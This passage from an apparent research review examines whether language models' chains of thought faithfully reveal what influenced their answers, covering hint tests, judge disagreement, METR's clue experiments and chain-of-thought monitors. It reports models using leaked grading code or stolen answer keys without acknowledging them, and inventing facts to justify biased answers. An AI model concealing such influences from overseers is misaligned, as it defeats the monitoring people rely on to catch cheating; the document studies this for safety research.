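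*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) found a third order of hint types. Models mentioned an answer attributed to a textbook in 71.8% of runs, a user's belief in 43.6%, metadata in 40.0% and a label marking one option as high-confidence in 36.4%. These figures are not faithfulness rates, because Mehta counted every run, including those in which the hint had no effect, and searched for keywords such as "notice" that can appear for other reasons. Still, they don't support the idea that models are especially open about leaks. Young's order also depends on the scoring method, since sycophancy hints had the highest rate of the five under a second method.

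Two experiments found that models rarely acknowledge the influence of an answer presented as their own. Consistency hints had the lowest acknowledgment rate in Young's experiment, and models acknowledged Chua and Evans's inserted answer at rates of 10% or less. Each experiment used its own wording, so their agreement is better evidence of a real difference between situations than the contrast between social pressure and rule-breaking.

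### Right hints and wrong hints

All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers. A 2026 replication of Chen and colleagues' experiment compared right and wrong hints on 30 models, including ten Claude, ten GPT and four Gemini models. All 30 were more faithful after following a wrong hint than a right one, and the median gap was 34 percentage points. An automated research program ran the experiments, but a person designed nearly all of them.

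Right hints are hard to study with this method. A right hint can change an answer only if the model got the question wrong without it, and strong models get few questions wrong. For most models, the right-hint results came from 14 to 63 MMLU questions and 11 to 83 GPQA questions, each repeated with the six hints. The size of the gap for any one model is therefore uncertain, though it would be surprising for all 30 gaps to be in the same direction by chance.

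The gap may also arise because a model can get a question right the second time without using the hint, so its reasoning has no influence to acknowledge. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 GPQA questions twice without hints. Of the 52 it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If correct hints had been present, a hint test would have counted those 16 answers as influenced by them, and probably as unfaithful.

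The replication checked for this by asking each such question five times in total without a hint and dropping it if the model ever answered correctly. This removed about 41% of the questions and cut the median gap to 19 points, but the gap remained in all 30 models. The judge had also required the reasoning both to mention the hint and to depend on it, and dependence is hard to see when a model also gives a sound argument for the right answer. A second check therefore accepted any mention of the hint. The median gap was then 21 points, and it again remained in every model. Each check removed over a third of the gap, so applying both might shrink it further.

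This is probably because a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own reasoning, while a right one often does not. Cornish and Rogers (2025) observed this conflict directly in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave R1 a set of 445 logic puzzles about the order of objects, such as birds on a branch, and added a developer's note that the correct answer was A. R1 mentioned the note in 283 of the 299 cases where A was wrong (94.6%) and in 2 of the 146 where A was correct (1.4%).

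The harmful note changed a correct answer to A in 31 cases, and R1 acknowledged the note in 30 of them. R1 often solved the puzzle correctly at first, then tried to reinterpret the clues to fit A, and gave A with caveats. In one case it worked out that the raven was second from the right, found that this contradicted the note, and suggested that positions might be counted from the other end.

Cornish and Rogers counted every case, so the contrast between 94.6% and 1.4% does not compare faithfulness rates. R1 had solved all but one of the puzzles without a hint, so the helpful note had almost no wrong answers to correct. R1 may have solved the puzzle and ignored the note. Cornish and Rogers reply that ignoring a hint is a choice that faithful reasoning would report. That standard seems too demanding, since no explanation lists everything that made no difference.

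They have a better argument from how often R1 checked its work. Without a hint, R1 rechecked its reasoning or considered alternatives in about 62% of the puzzles whose answer was A. This fell to 45% with the helpful note and rose to 99.7% with the harmful one. R1 almost never mentioned the helpful note, but the drop suggests that the note probably influenced its reasoning, even if it didn't change the answer.

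These results suggest that chains of thought reveal an influence most reliably when it leads the model away from an answer it could have defended. This makes them more useful for catching a model that someone has misled than one that cheats successfully, because a stolen answer key usually contains the right answers. A test that uses only wrong hints will probably overestimate how often the reasoning would reveal such cheating.

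### Do recent models still follow hints?

A faithfulness rate can be measured only on cases where a hint influenced the answer, and Anthropic has reported that these are disappearing. In its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, it has described the hint test as uninformative or unworkable for recent Claude models because those models no longer regularly show the misbehaviour the test requires. In the card for Claude Opus 4, it said more cautiously that the model used the hints much less and "in some settings essentially not at all".

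METR had the same difficulty with an older model. When it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet hard math problems without answer options, the model ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time. METR eventually wrote a prompt to make models use the clues, because the few remaining cases would have been a biased sample. For example, a model might use a clue mainly when it is also likely to hide things.

The 30-model replication shows that the broader statements were wrong. All ten Claude models still changed answers to match hints, though the newer ones did so less often than the models Chen and colleagues tested. Claude Fable 5 followed wrong hints most often of the ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results help explain the disagreement. The model hardly ever followed a wrong sycophancy hint, but it followed the wrong visual pattern on 24% of eligible questions and the leaked grading code even more often.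 An evaluator who used only the sycophancy hint could reasonably have concluded that the test no longer worked.

Newer models are not always more transparent either. GPT-5 was fairly faithful in the replication, but the later GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most of the models tested and rarely acknowledged them. OpenAI releases only summaries of these models' reasoning, which may have left out some acknowledgements. Young found the opposite trend in two other families, with DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scoring higher than DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-27B scoring higher than the older QwQ-32B. But on sycophancy hints, Qwen3.5-27B scored 41 points lower than QwQ-32B.

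### A weak trait, a stable profile or an artefact?

These results could reflect a weak general trait. Two of the 12 models in Young's experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, are above the average on all five hints, and Seed-1.6-Flash is below it on all five. A single score would help someone choose between DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and Seed-1.6-Flash, but for most of the models in between, changing the hint can reverse the order.

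The differences could also come from which cases are counted as influenced. Models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason, in about 1% to 5% of runs according to Chua and Evans. These changes matter most for weak hints. In Young's data, 11% of runs with consistency hints were counted as influenced, compared with 54% for the stolen key, so the same number of accidental matches would lower the admission rate for consistency hints much more.

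If 2% of all runs had landed on the hinted option by accident, removing them would raise the consistency rate from 35.5% to about 43% and the stolen-key rate from 79.4% to about 82%. At 5%, the rates would be about 66% and 87%. Five percent is close to a worst case, because accidental changes should be spread over several options, and half of the original 44-point gap would still remain. Selection can exaggerate the differences between hints, but they would probably exist without it.

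The reported rate can depend heavily on which cases are counted. In Cornish and Rogers's data on the developer's note, the rate is 97% if we count only the 31 cases in which a correct answer changed to A, and 64% if we count all 445. Mehta's rates over all runs ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for Qwen3-235B, but a low rate over all runs may only mean that the model ignored the hints.

The remaining possibility is that each model has a stable if-then profile. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, acknowledges grader hints but not professor hints. Sampling error is too small to explain most of the interaction between model and hint in Young's data, so many of these patterns would probably reappear on new questions with the same hints. Young has published the raw outputs, so anyone could check this by splitting the 498 questions in half and comparing each model's profiles on the two halves.

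That would show only that the profiles are stable for Young's exact wording. Predicting a model's behaviour with other hints would require knowing which features of a situation matter, as Mischel and Shoda did for the campers. Nobody has yet shown whether the important feature for language models is the hint's source, its ethical status, the instruction that comes with it or some detail of its format. R1, for example, acknowledged the professor's opinion at similar rates in two experiments, 59% in Chua and Evans's and 62% in Young's. But it acknowledged an illicitly obtained answer 19% of the time in Chen and colleagues' experiment and 88% of the time in Young's, which used a different wording, a later version of the model and a different judge.

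## Does transparency depend on the task and on where one looks?

According to the leading proposal, whether a model mentions a cue that influences its answer depends on whether it has to write to use the cue. A language model generates text in small units called tokens, computing each one in a single pass through its network. If a model can get from the cue to an answer in one pass, it can use the cue without writing anything about it. But when a cue takes several steps to work out, the model usually has to write down intermediate results, which a reader can see.

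*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. Standard training rewards a model for doing its task well, so the task shapes the chain of thought much more than a future monitor's needs do. A model may not mention the professor simply because writing "the professor says B" would not help it choose B.

### Cues that take work to use

METR tested the proposal in August 2025. Its researchers first found that every model they tested could use three of Anthropic's original clues (the professor, the metadata and the grading code) without any written reasoning. They then assembled 131 clues ranging from simple to complex. One, hidden in a note about a software change, gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

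METR graded each clue by measuring a model's confidence in the clue's answer when it had to reply immediately. It counted a clue as requiring reasoning if that confidence was 1% or less. METR attached the clues to maths problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers and the problems were not multiple choice, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

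In 21,272 runs with clues that required reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than the one in the hint test, because a model could pass by working through the clue's arithmetic while writing that it had seen the numbers in a dream. When METR counted models as faithful only if they acknowledged the clue, they were not reliably faithful, even with clues complex enough that they had to write out their working.

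A model's written reasoning may be enough for a monitor to detect what influenced its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of a model's behaviour. The property may be an influence on the answer, a step in the process (such as applying a certain theorem) or a feature of the outcome (such as cheating on a coding task). METR tested whether a monitor could detect an influence. It gave the monitor, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the solver had used a clue. The monitor caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not.

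It also caught about 99% of the runs with clues that needed no reasoning. The difficulty of the problems probably helped, because a real solution takes a long derivation and it is easy to notice when one is missing. On a multiple-choice question about law, a model can write a plausible case for the wrong option, so a monitor would have less evidence to use.

In 2026, Dhoot compared simple and complex hints on 11 models from six families, replicating an experiment that Scott Emmons and colleagues had run on Gemini models. The questions were graduate-level science problems that each model could answer at least half the time. A simple hint stated a wrong answer outright. A complex hint encoded it, for instance by telling the model to number the letters from A = 0, add X and D, and take the remainder after dividing by 4. (The sum is 23 + 3 = 26, the remainder is 2, and the answer is C.)

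Dhoot measured hidden influence as how often a model adopted the hinted answer without saying so, minus how often it gave that answer with no hint. With simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, no model exceeded 5 points. Hidden influence therefore depends heavily on the hint. GPT-5.5 had the most hidden influence with simple hints, while Qwen3-32B had the most with complex ones. This change in ranking is weaker evidence, because 60 questions per model are too few to separate the complex-hint scores, which are all close to zero.

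The scores for complex hints may also be low either because models followed the hints openly or because they mostly ignored them. Dhoot could not tell whether models that ignored the hints were unable to decode them or less inclined to use them. Inability seems less likely, because nearly every model decoded such hints almost perfectly when Dhoot asked it to and let it reason.

Dhoot also measured how much each model needed written reasoning by comparing its accuracy at decoding a hint when it could reason first with its accuracy when it had to answer immediately. The need depended on the combination of model and task. Most models needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Almost all models could solve short logic puzzles immediately, but OLMo-3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B had to write out their reasoning.

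Dhoot's results do not support a simple rule that this need determines transparency. Under such a rule, models would change rank from task to task, and testers could predict the changes from what each model can do in one pass. Each model would have an if-then profile with a known cause. But no model followed any type of encoded hint silently in more than 30% of cases, and silence had little relation to need. Models often wrote out the decoding even when they could have skipped it. Perhaps models nearly always show their working when they need to write, but may also show it when they don't, out of habits acquired in training.

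One older result seems to contradict the proposal. Anthropic reports in its summary of Chen and colleagues' study that faithfulness was lower on average when the question was harder. However, the relevant difficulty is that of using the hint, and a harder question does not increase it, since a model that cannot solve a chemistry problem can still copy the letter its user suggested.

### Nudged reasoning

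When a hint affects a model's answer but goes unmentioned, the model might have chosen the hinted option immediately and then made up a justification. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) propose a different explanation, which they call nudged reasoning. A model makes many small choices as it reasons, such as which fact to recall, how to phrase it and whether to double-check, and the hint biases each one slightly towards the hinted answer.

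The researchers tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1. The model answered each multiple-choice question 100 times with a professor's hint and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the model chose the hinted wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more often with the hint. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They cut it off after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on. Each time, they pasted the opening into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times.

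The model gave the hinted answer more often as they transplanted more text, and the increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. Because the model finished the reasoning without the professor's opinion in its prompt, the bias must have come from the text itself. The hint also made the model less likely to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the prompt included the hint.

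Small nudges can add up. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of choosing B, and each of ten sentences multiplies the odds of B by 1.25. The first sentence raises the chance to only about 12%, but all ten together raise it to about 51%. A reader who checked the sentences one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

The same study found a similar process in hiring decisions, where Qwen3-8B judged identical résumés under names that suggested different genders and ethnicities. The names shifted which points the model raised, such as whether a candidate was too senior for the job, and these points affected whether it recommended an interview. The transplant experiment used only one small model, one type of hint and 40 hand-picked chains of thought, so it shows that nudging happens but not how often.

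Chance may also partly determine whether a nudged model mentions the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* reports an experiment in which three small models answered each question many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B and below 50% for the other two. With the metadata and black-square hints, extra attempts made little difference. The chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts can be far higher than the chance of a mention in the single attempt a monitor normally sees. A model that mentioned the professor in only 13% of independent attempts would still mention him at least once in 16 attempts 89% of the time.

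Nudging should work best when a model has no firm opinion. Consistent with this, *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that unfaithful reasoning was more common when the model's initial belief was weak, while reasoning that left the answer unchanged was more common when that belief was strong. So reasoning can be unfaithful even when the model had not already settled on an answer.

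### Influences that stay hidden in necessary reasoning

Bürger and colleagues found hidden influences even where the model could not have answered without reasoning. In one task, Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. They deleted one fact at a time and compared how often the model gave the correct diagnosis. They counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving that diagnosis immediately.

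From the two success rates, they calculated the smallest share of correct diagnoses that the fact must have influenced:

minimum share influenced = (success rate with the fact − success rate without it) ÷ success rate with the fact

If a model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it does not, then sex must have influenced at least 10/50, or 20%, of its correct diagnoses. Transparent reasoning should therefore present sex as a factor in at least 20% of them. In the actual experiment, the minimum was 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry labelled "query on thyroxine", a thyroid hormone. The models almost never presented either as a factor in their reasoning, although they often began by copying out all the patient's details.

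The researchers tested whether the model had reasoned about everything else and brought in the patient's sex only at the end. They took reasoning written without the fact and added the fact to the prompt at the point where the model had settled on its answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have passed through the written reasoning, which fits the nudging account.

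These findings are compatible with METR's if transparency depends on whether the model must write about the influence itself. Decoding a clue takes several consecutive steps devoted to it, whereas a patient's sex can affect a diagnosis without any such step. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable only when an influence requires a long enough run of these steps, though they have not tested this. They studied models with at most 31 billion parameters on harmless tasks. If the pattern holds more widely, written reasoning will reveal an elaborate plan, which takes many steps to work out, more reliably than a prejudice, which can affect an answer without being written down.

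### The same model on different tasks and in different languages

Researchers had linked transparency to the task before anyone used the current hint tests. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake and checked whether its answer changed. This measures reliance, or how far the answer depends on the written reasoning, not whether that reasoning names every influence. The table gives their results for one model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The reliance score is roughly how often cutting the reasoning short changed the model's answer, averaged over all possible cutoff points.

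| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Reliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | .44 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | .26 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | .11 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 68% | 71% | .12 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | .12 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | .07 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | .05 |
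| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | .02 |

The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on each of the last three tasks. The model's reliance on its reasoning correlated closely with how badly it did without reasoning (rank correlation of about .92), but not with how much the reasoning helped. On LogiQA, for example, the model relied on its reasoning a good deal but gained only one point of accuracy.

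Model size also affected how much models relied on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, reliance fell as the models got larger and as the sums got easier. These models usually wrote only three to six sentences of reasoning, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current reasoning models, but the pattern fits Dhoot's finding that the need for reasoning depends on the model and the task together.

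Translating a question changes how much relevant knowledge a model can draw on without changing what is asked. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, gave four small models 1,347 questions in eight languages. They replaced one word of the reasoning with its opposite and checked whether the model's confidence in its answer fell. On questions of knowledge, such as medicine and world religions, confidence fell for 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, which has far less training text. On mathematics and logic, changing the word had about the same average effect in every language, presumably because a model has to work out those answers in any language.

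The Yoruba figure comes from a selective sample, since the models produced usable reasoning and an answer for only 35% of Yoruba questions, compared with 97% of English ones. The need for reasoning also explains differences between languages better than differences between answers. Models relied more on their reasoning in languages where they were less confident, but within a language they did not rely on it more for answers they were less confident in.

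The languages and subjects with higher reliance were only partly the same across the four models. Correlations between pairs of models ranged from .10 to .52, so even the most similar pair shared only about 27% of the variation. Reliance clearly varies with language and subject, but much of the pattern is specific to each model or is noise.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found that how much models rely on their reasoning varies with language. Resck and colleagues compare this with another multilingual study, in which models' reasoning almost never mentioned misleading hints. They point out that the findings need not conflict, because a model can follow its reasoning closely even when that reasoning omits something that influenced it.

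### Unfaithful reasoning without planted hints

All the hint tests rely on an artificial hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, avoided hints by asking each question in two orders. For example, they asked whether Lota in Chile has a larger area than Buffalo, New York, and separately whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota, so one answer should be yes and the other no. They wrote 7,400 such pairs and collected ten chains of thought for every question.

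A pair of questions counted as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always answered yes both when asked whether one film came out before another and when asked the same question with the films swapped, giving different release dates for the same film to justify its answers.

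The rates ranged from 3.2% to 19.6% of pairs. They are not comparable with hint-test rates, which exclude cases with no known influence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 16.3% without extended thinking, 3.2% when it could think for up to 1,024 tokens, and about 7.4% with up to 64,000. DeepSeek-R1, at 5.3%, was more faithful than Claude without extended thinking or with the 64,000-token limit, but less faithful than Claude with the 1,024-token limit. So which of two models is more faithful can depend on a setting that the user chooses.

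Part of the explanation is that Claude often declined to answer with the short limit. It did so at least once in ten attempts on 54.6% of the questions, compared with 13.8% with the long limit. Declining to guess is sensible when a question is obscure, but it is not the same as explaining a guess faithfully.

The contradictions may also arise without rationalisation. Reversing a question might change which facts the model recalls, and those facts might then lead it to its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but doubt that it explains all of the contradictions, partly because they could detect some of the bias inside the models before the reasoning began. The models also failed in different ways. In a manual check, R1 had altered facts in 79% of its unfaithful pairs, compared with 36% for Claude without extended thinking. In 84% of its unfaithful pairs, Claude had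 kept the same reasoning but failed to switch its answer between yes and no, which looks more like a careless error than rationalisation.

### The reasoning and the final answer

How transparent a model appears also depends on which part of its output one reads. In *Lie to Me*, Young searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words such as "professor" and "unauthorized". On average, the 12 models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. The table shows eight of the models.

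| Model | Hint mentioned in reasoning | Hint mentioned in final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |

A keyword search is cruder than a judge because it counts "the professor is probably wrong" as a mention and misses paraphrases. These errors make the figures less precise, but they are unlikely to explain a gap as large as GPT-OSS-120B's, between 93% and zero.

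Every model mentions hints less often in its final answers than in its reasoning, and the models' ranking changes too. Seed-1.6-Flash mentions hints least often in its reasoning but more often than five of the other seven models in its final answers. The two models that Young recommends for monitoring, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and GPT-OSS-120B, hardly ever mention a hint in the final answer, so the recommendation makes sense for a company that reads the reasoning but not for a user who sees only the answers.

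Young describes the gap as suppression, which goes further than the evidence. The prompt told models to select exactly one answer, and a short reply may leave no room for explanation. A reply of "B" conceals much less than one that cites the chemistry of enzyme B as the reason when the professor's opinion determined the answer. The keyword counts do not distinguish these cases, so they show what a reader would miss, but not how often a final answer would mislead them.

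*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two small models that run the same network layers several times for each token. Monitors that saw only the models' actions did much worse than monitors that could read their reasoning.

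## How much of the variation comes from the way faithfulness is measured?

Changing only the judge can move a model's faithfulness rate by as much as 30 percentage points. Young showed this with the 10,276 influenced cases from *Lie to Me*, keeping the models, questions, hints and written reasoning the same.

### Three judges, one set of answers

The simplest judge was a list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". A case counted as faithful if any pattern matched the reasoning. Another judge, which Young calls the pipeline, began with the same list and sent the unmatched cases to three language models, which decided by majority vote. The last judge, Claude Sonnet 4, read every case and decided whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The overall faithfulness rate was 74.4% with the pattern list, 82.6% with the pipeline and 69.7% with the Sonnet judge.

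The gap between the pipeline and the Sonnet judge depends heavily on the hint.

| Hint | Influenced cases | Pipeline | Sonnet judge | Difference in points | Cases judged differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | +43.4 | 44% |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | +33.1 | 49% |
| Stolen key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | +9.0 | 18% |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | +2.9 | 19% |
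| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | -9.5 | 29% |

The table omits the pattern list because Young's figures for it conflict. The rates by hint work out to about 82% overall, but the rates by model work out to the published 74.4%.

The pipeline and the Sonnet judge rank the five hints differently, with a rank correlation of only about .20. Sycophancy hints have the highest faithfulness rate under the pipeline but the second lowest under the Sonnet judge, while metadata hints move from last to third. Anyone explaining why models admit to using leaked answers but not to following a professor's suggestion therefore has to specify what counts as admitting it.

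Two of Young's papers reach opposite conclusions about sycophancy hints. *Lie to Me* reports that they have one of the lowest faithfulness rates. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched nearly the same cases for keywords and called sycophancy the most transparent hint, because a word such as "professor" or "expert" appeared in both the reasoning and the final answer in 58.8% of the influenced cases. Young acknowledges that the change of method may explain the reversal.

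### Mention and dependence

Most of the disagreement arises because the patterns check whether the reasoning mentions the hint, while the Sonnet judge checks whether the reasoning depends on it. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, then analyses the chemistry and also arrives at B. The pipeline accepts this because the text mentions the professor, but the Sonnet judge rejects it because the stated reason for the answer is the chemistry.

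Metadata hints can produce disagreement in the opposite direction. In one of Young's examples, a model writes that an answer fits "the expected format". None of the patterns match, but the Sonnet judge interprets the phrase as a reference to the answer key in the metadata. That seems a generous reading, and it shows that a judge looking for dependence isn't always stricter than pattern matching.

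Young considers both standards defensible. But in all these cases, the answer changed after the experimenter added a hint. If the professor's opinion caused the switch, reasoning that presents B as an independent conclusion misdescribes how the model reached it, even if it mentions the professor. The dependence standard is therefore closer to what faithfulness means. The mention standard may still be more useful to a monitor, since the professor's name is enough to prompt a closer look.

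The distinction also changes the meaning of the most striking interaction in Young's data. According to the Sonnet judge, Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged nearly all influential grader hints but only about a quarter of influential sycophancy hints. But the pipeline rejected only about 14 of the model's 1,308 influenced cases across all five hints. So Qwen3.5-27B almost always mentions the professor in the sycophancy hint, but how often it presents a hint as a reason for its answer depends on the hint.

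### How much do the judges agree?

Two judges who both accept most cases will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the judges agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree. For sycophancy hints, the verdicts were:

| | Sonnet judge: faithful | Sonnet judge: unfaithful |
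|---|---|---|
| Pipeline: faithful | 1,095 | 883 |
| Pipeline: unfaithful | 2 | 54 |

The pipeline and the Sonnet judge both accepted 1,095 of the 2,034 cases and both rejected 54, so observed agreement is 1,149 ÷ 2,034, or .565. The pipeline accepted 97.2% of cases and the Sonnet judge 53.9%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept .972 × .539 = .524 of cases and both would reject .028 × .461 = .013, so expected agreement is .537. Kappa is therefore (.565 − .537) ÷ (1 − .537), or about .06.

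The pipeline accepted so many cases that kappa could not have exceeded about .064 with these acceptance rates, so its low value does not mean that the judges disagree almost completely. The Sonnet judge has a much higher standard, but the two seldom contradict each other about which cases are more transparent, since the pipeline accepted all but two of the 1,097 cases that the Sonnet judge accepted.

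The disagreement over consistency hints is more serious. The pipeline rejected 52 of the 231 cases that the Sonnet judge accepted, compared with about 72 expected if their verdicts were unrelated. Kappa is .11. The pipeline's higher acceptance rate accounts for only about two thirds of the 319 disagreements.

Grader hints have the highest kappa, .42, and almost equal faithfulness rates under the two judges. Even so, the judges disagreed on 543 cases. The pipeline alone classified 313 of them as faithful and the Sonnet judge alone classified 230 as faithful, so most of the disagreement cancelled out in the overall rates.

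### Which model comes first?

The choice of judge affects comparisons between models because it changes their scores by different amounts. Qwen3.5-27B scores 30.6 points higher under the pipeline than under the Sonnet judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think scores 9.1 points lower. When the Sonnet judge replaces the pipeline, Qwen3.5-27B falls from first place to seventh and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think rises from ninth to third.

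The two rankings of the 12 models have a correlation of .67. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from .16 to .90, so the agreement could be weak or strong. The judges order 15 of the 66 pairs of models differently. *Lie to Me* calls the rankings stable under both methods, but they are stable only near the top and bottom. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale is first or second under either judge, and Seed-1.6-Flash is last under both.

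Some of the changes in rank may come from practical details of the pipeline. Young's panel received only the first 4,000 characters of each chain of thought, roughly 1,000 tokens. The median chain of thought from OLMo-3.1-32B-Think was 3,290 tokens, so the panel would have missed many acknowledgements that came late.

The comparison shows how much the score depends on the judge. It cannot show which judge made fewer mistakes, because Young had no human labels to compare them with.

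### Why DeepSeek-R1 has three scores

The pipeline gives DeepSeek-R1 a faithfulness score of 94.8%, and the Sonnet judge gives it 74.8%. Both scores cover the same 1,193 influenced cases, so the entire 20-point difference comes from how the cases were judged.

The 39% comes from Chen and colleagues' experiment. Young suggests three reasons for the gap between 39% and 74.8%: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a judge with a broader definition of acknowledgement. The wording of the hints differed considerably. In Chen and colleagues' sycophancy hint, the user suggested an answer but asked for the model's view, whereas Young's hint cited a Stanford professor with expertise in the subject. Chen and colleagues' message about unauthorised access left the model to decide whether to use the information, while Young's told it to do so.

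The method of averaging may matter as much as any of these. Young's 74.8% acknowledgment rate for R1 pools all cases, and giving the five hints equal weight lowers it to 66.6%. Chen and colleagues also included the black-square pattern, which R1 almost never acknowledged. Adding a sixth hint with a rate of zero to Young's five would lower the average to about 55%. If Chen and colleagues weighted their hints equally, the mix of hints could explain about half of the 36-point gap. They also included hints that pointed to the right answer, which models acknowledge less often than wrong hints.

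The 30-model replication used Chen and colleagues' wording, but R1 followed wrong hints much less often than Chen and colleagues had reported. The replicators could not explain the difference. They ran some of the same questions through a second hosting company and got similar results, so a faulty copy of the model is an unlikely explanation.

R1 also appeared much more faithful in the replication, and the judge seems to be part of the reason. R1 scored far above the original result when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, but close to it when the older Claude 3 Opus judged the same transcripts. The replicators had to write their own instructions for the judges because Chen and colleagues had not published theirs word for word. An early draft told the judges to lean towards "unfaithful" when unsure. This instruction mattered much less than the choice of judge, usually changing the results by less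 than 1%, and by about 4% for Claude 3 Opus.

In one disputed case, a competent patient refused insulin. R1 reasoned that doctors should offer the treatment and respect her refusal, which was option C. It kept returning to leaked grading code that accepted only B, and at one point decided to follow it. Its reasoning ended in favour of C, but it then answered B. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the reasoning faithful because R1 had cited the code when it switched. Claude 3 Opus judged it unfaithful because R1 had argued against relying on the code. The text gives some support to both verdicts. In another case, Claude 3 Opus was the more lenient judge, so the two models do not differ only in strictness.

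No comparison so far isolates the effect of updates to R1, but the three figures need not conflict. Roughly speaking, 94.8% is how often R1 mentioned Young's hints, and 74.8% is how often the Sonnet judge classified R1's reasoning as dependent on them. The 39% is how often a different judge found that R1 acknowledged a different, subtler set of hints.

### Can reasoning be faithful but incomplete?

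Even if a judge identified every omission correctly, we would still not know what the omissions mean. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's answer results from too many calculations to describe in a few paragraphs, so an explanation might accurately report some of what mattered and leave out the rest.

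*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) also calls an unmentioned hint incompleteness, and it adds two other measures of faithfulness to the hint test. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats completeness as one part of faithfulness, together with sufficiency (the reasoning is enough to determine the answer) and necessity (the answer depends on the reasoning). Under this definition, an omission still makes the reasoning less faithful, so part of the dispute is about terminology.

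Zaman and Srivastava's first piece of evidence is that reasoning that fails the hint test often passes other tests. They took cases in which a professor's opinion had changed a model's answer to a school science question but the reasoning had not acknowledged it, and applied two other tests. In the first, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and counted it as faithful if the answer changed. In the second, they altered the model's parameters to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a time, and checked whether the answer it gave without any reasoning changed. On the first test, 45% of Gemma-3-4B's cases and 39% of Llama-3.2-3B's passed. On the second, the figures were 34% and 65%, which reversed the order of the two models.

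A defender of hint tests can reply that these alternatives instead measure whether an answer depends on the reasoning or on the knowledge behind it. If a model invents a chemical argument for B because a professor favours B, and then follows that argument, its reasoning may pass both tests even though the reader won't know about the professor.

Their second argument comes from the experiment with repeated attempts, which they score with faithful@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts acknowledges the hint. They had each model answer every question 128 times and kept the n attempts that gave the hinted answer. If c of those acknowledge the hint, then:

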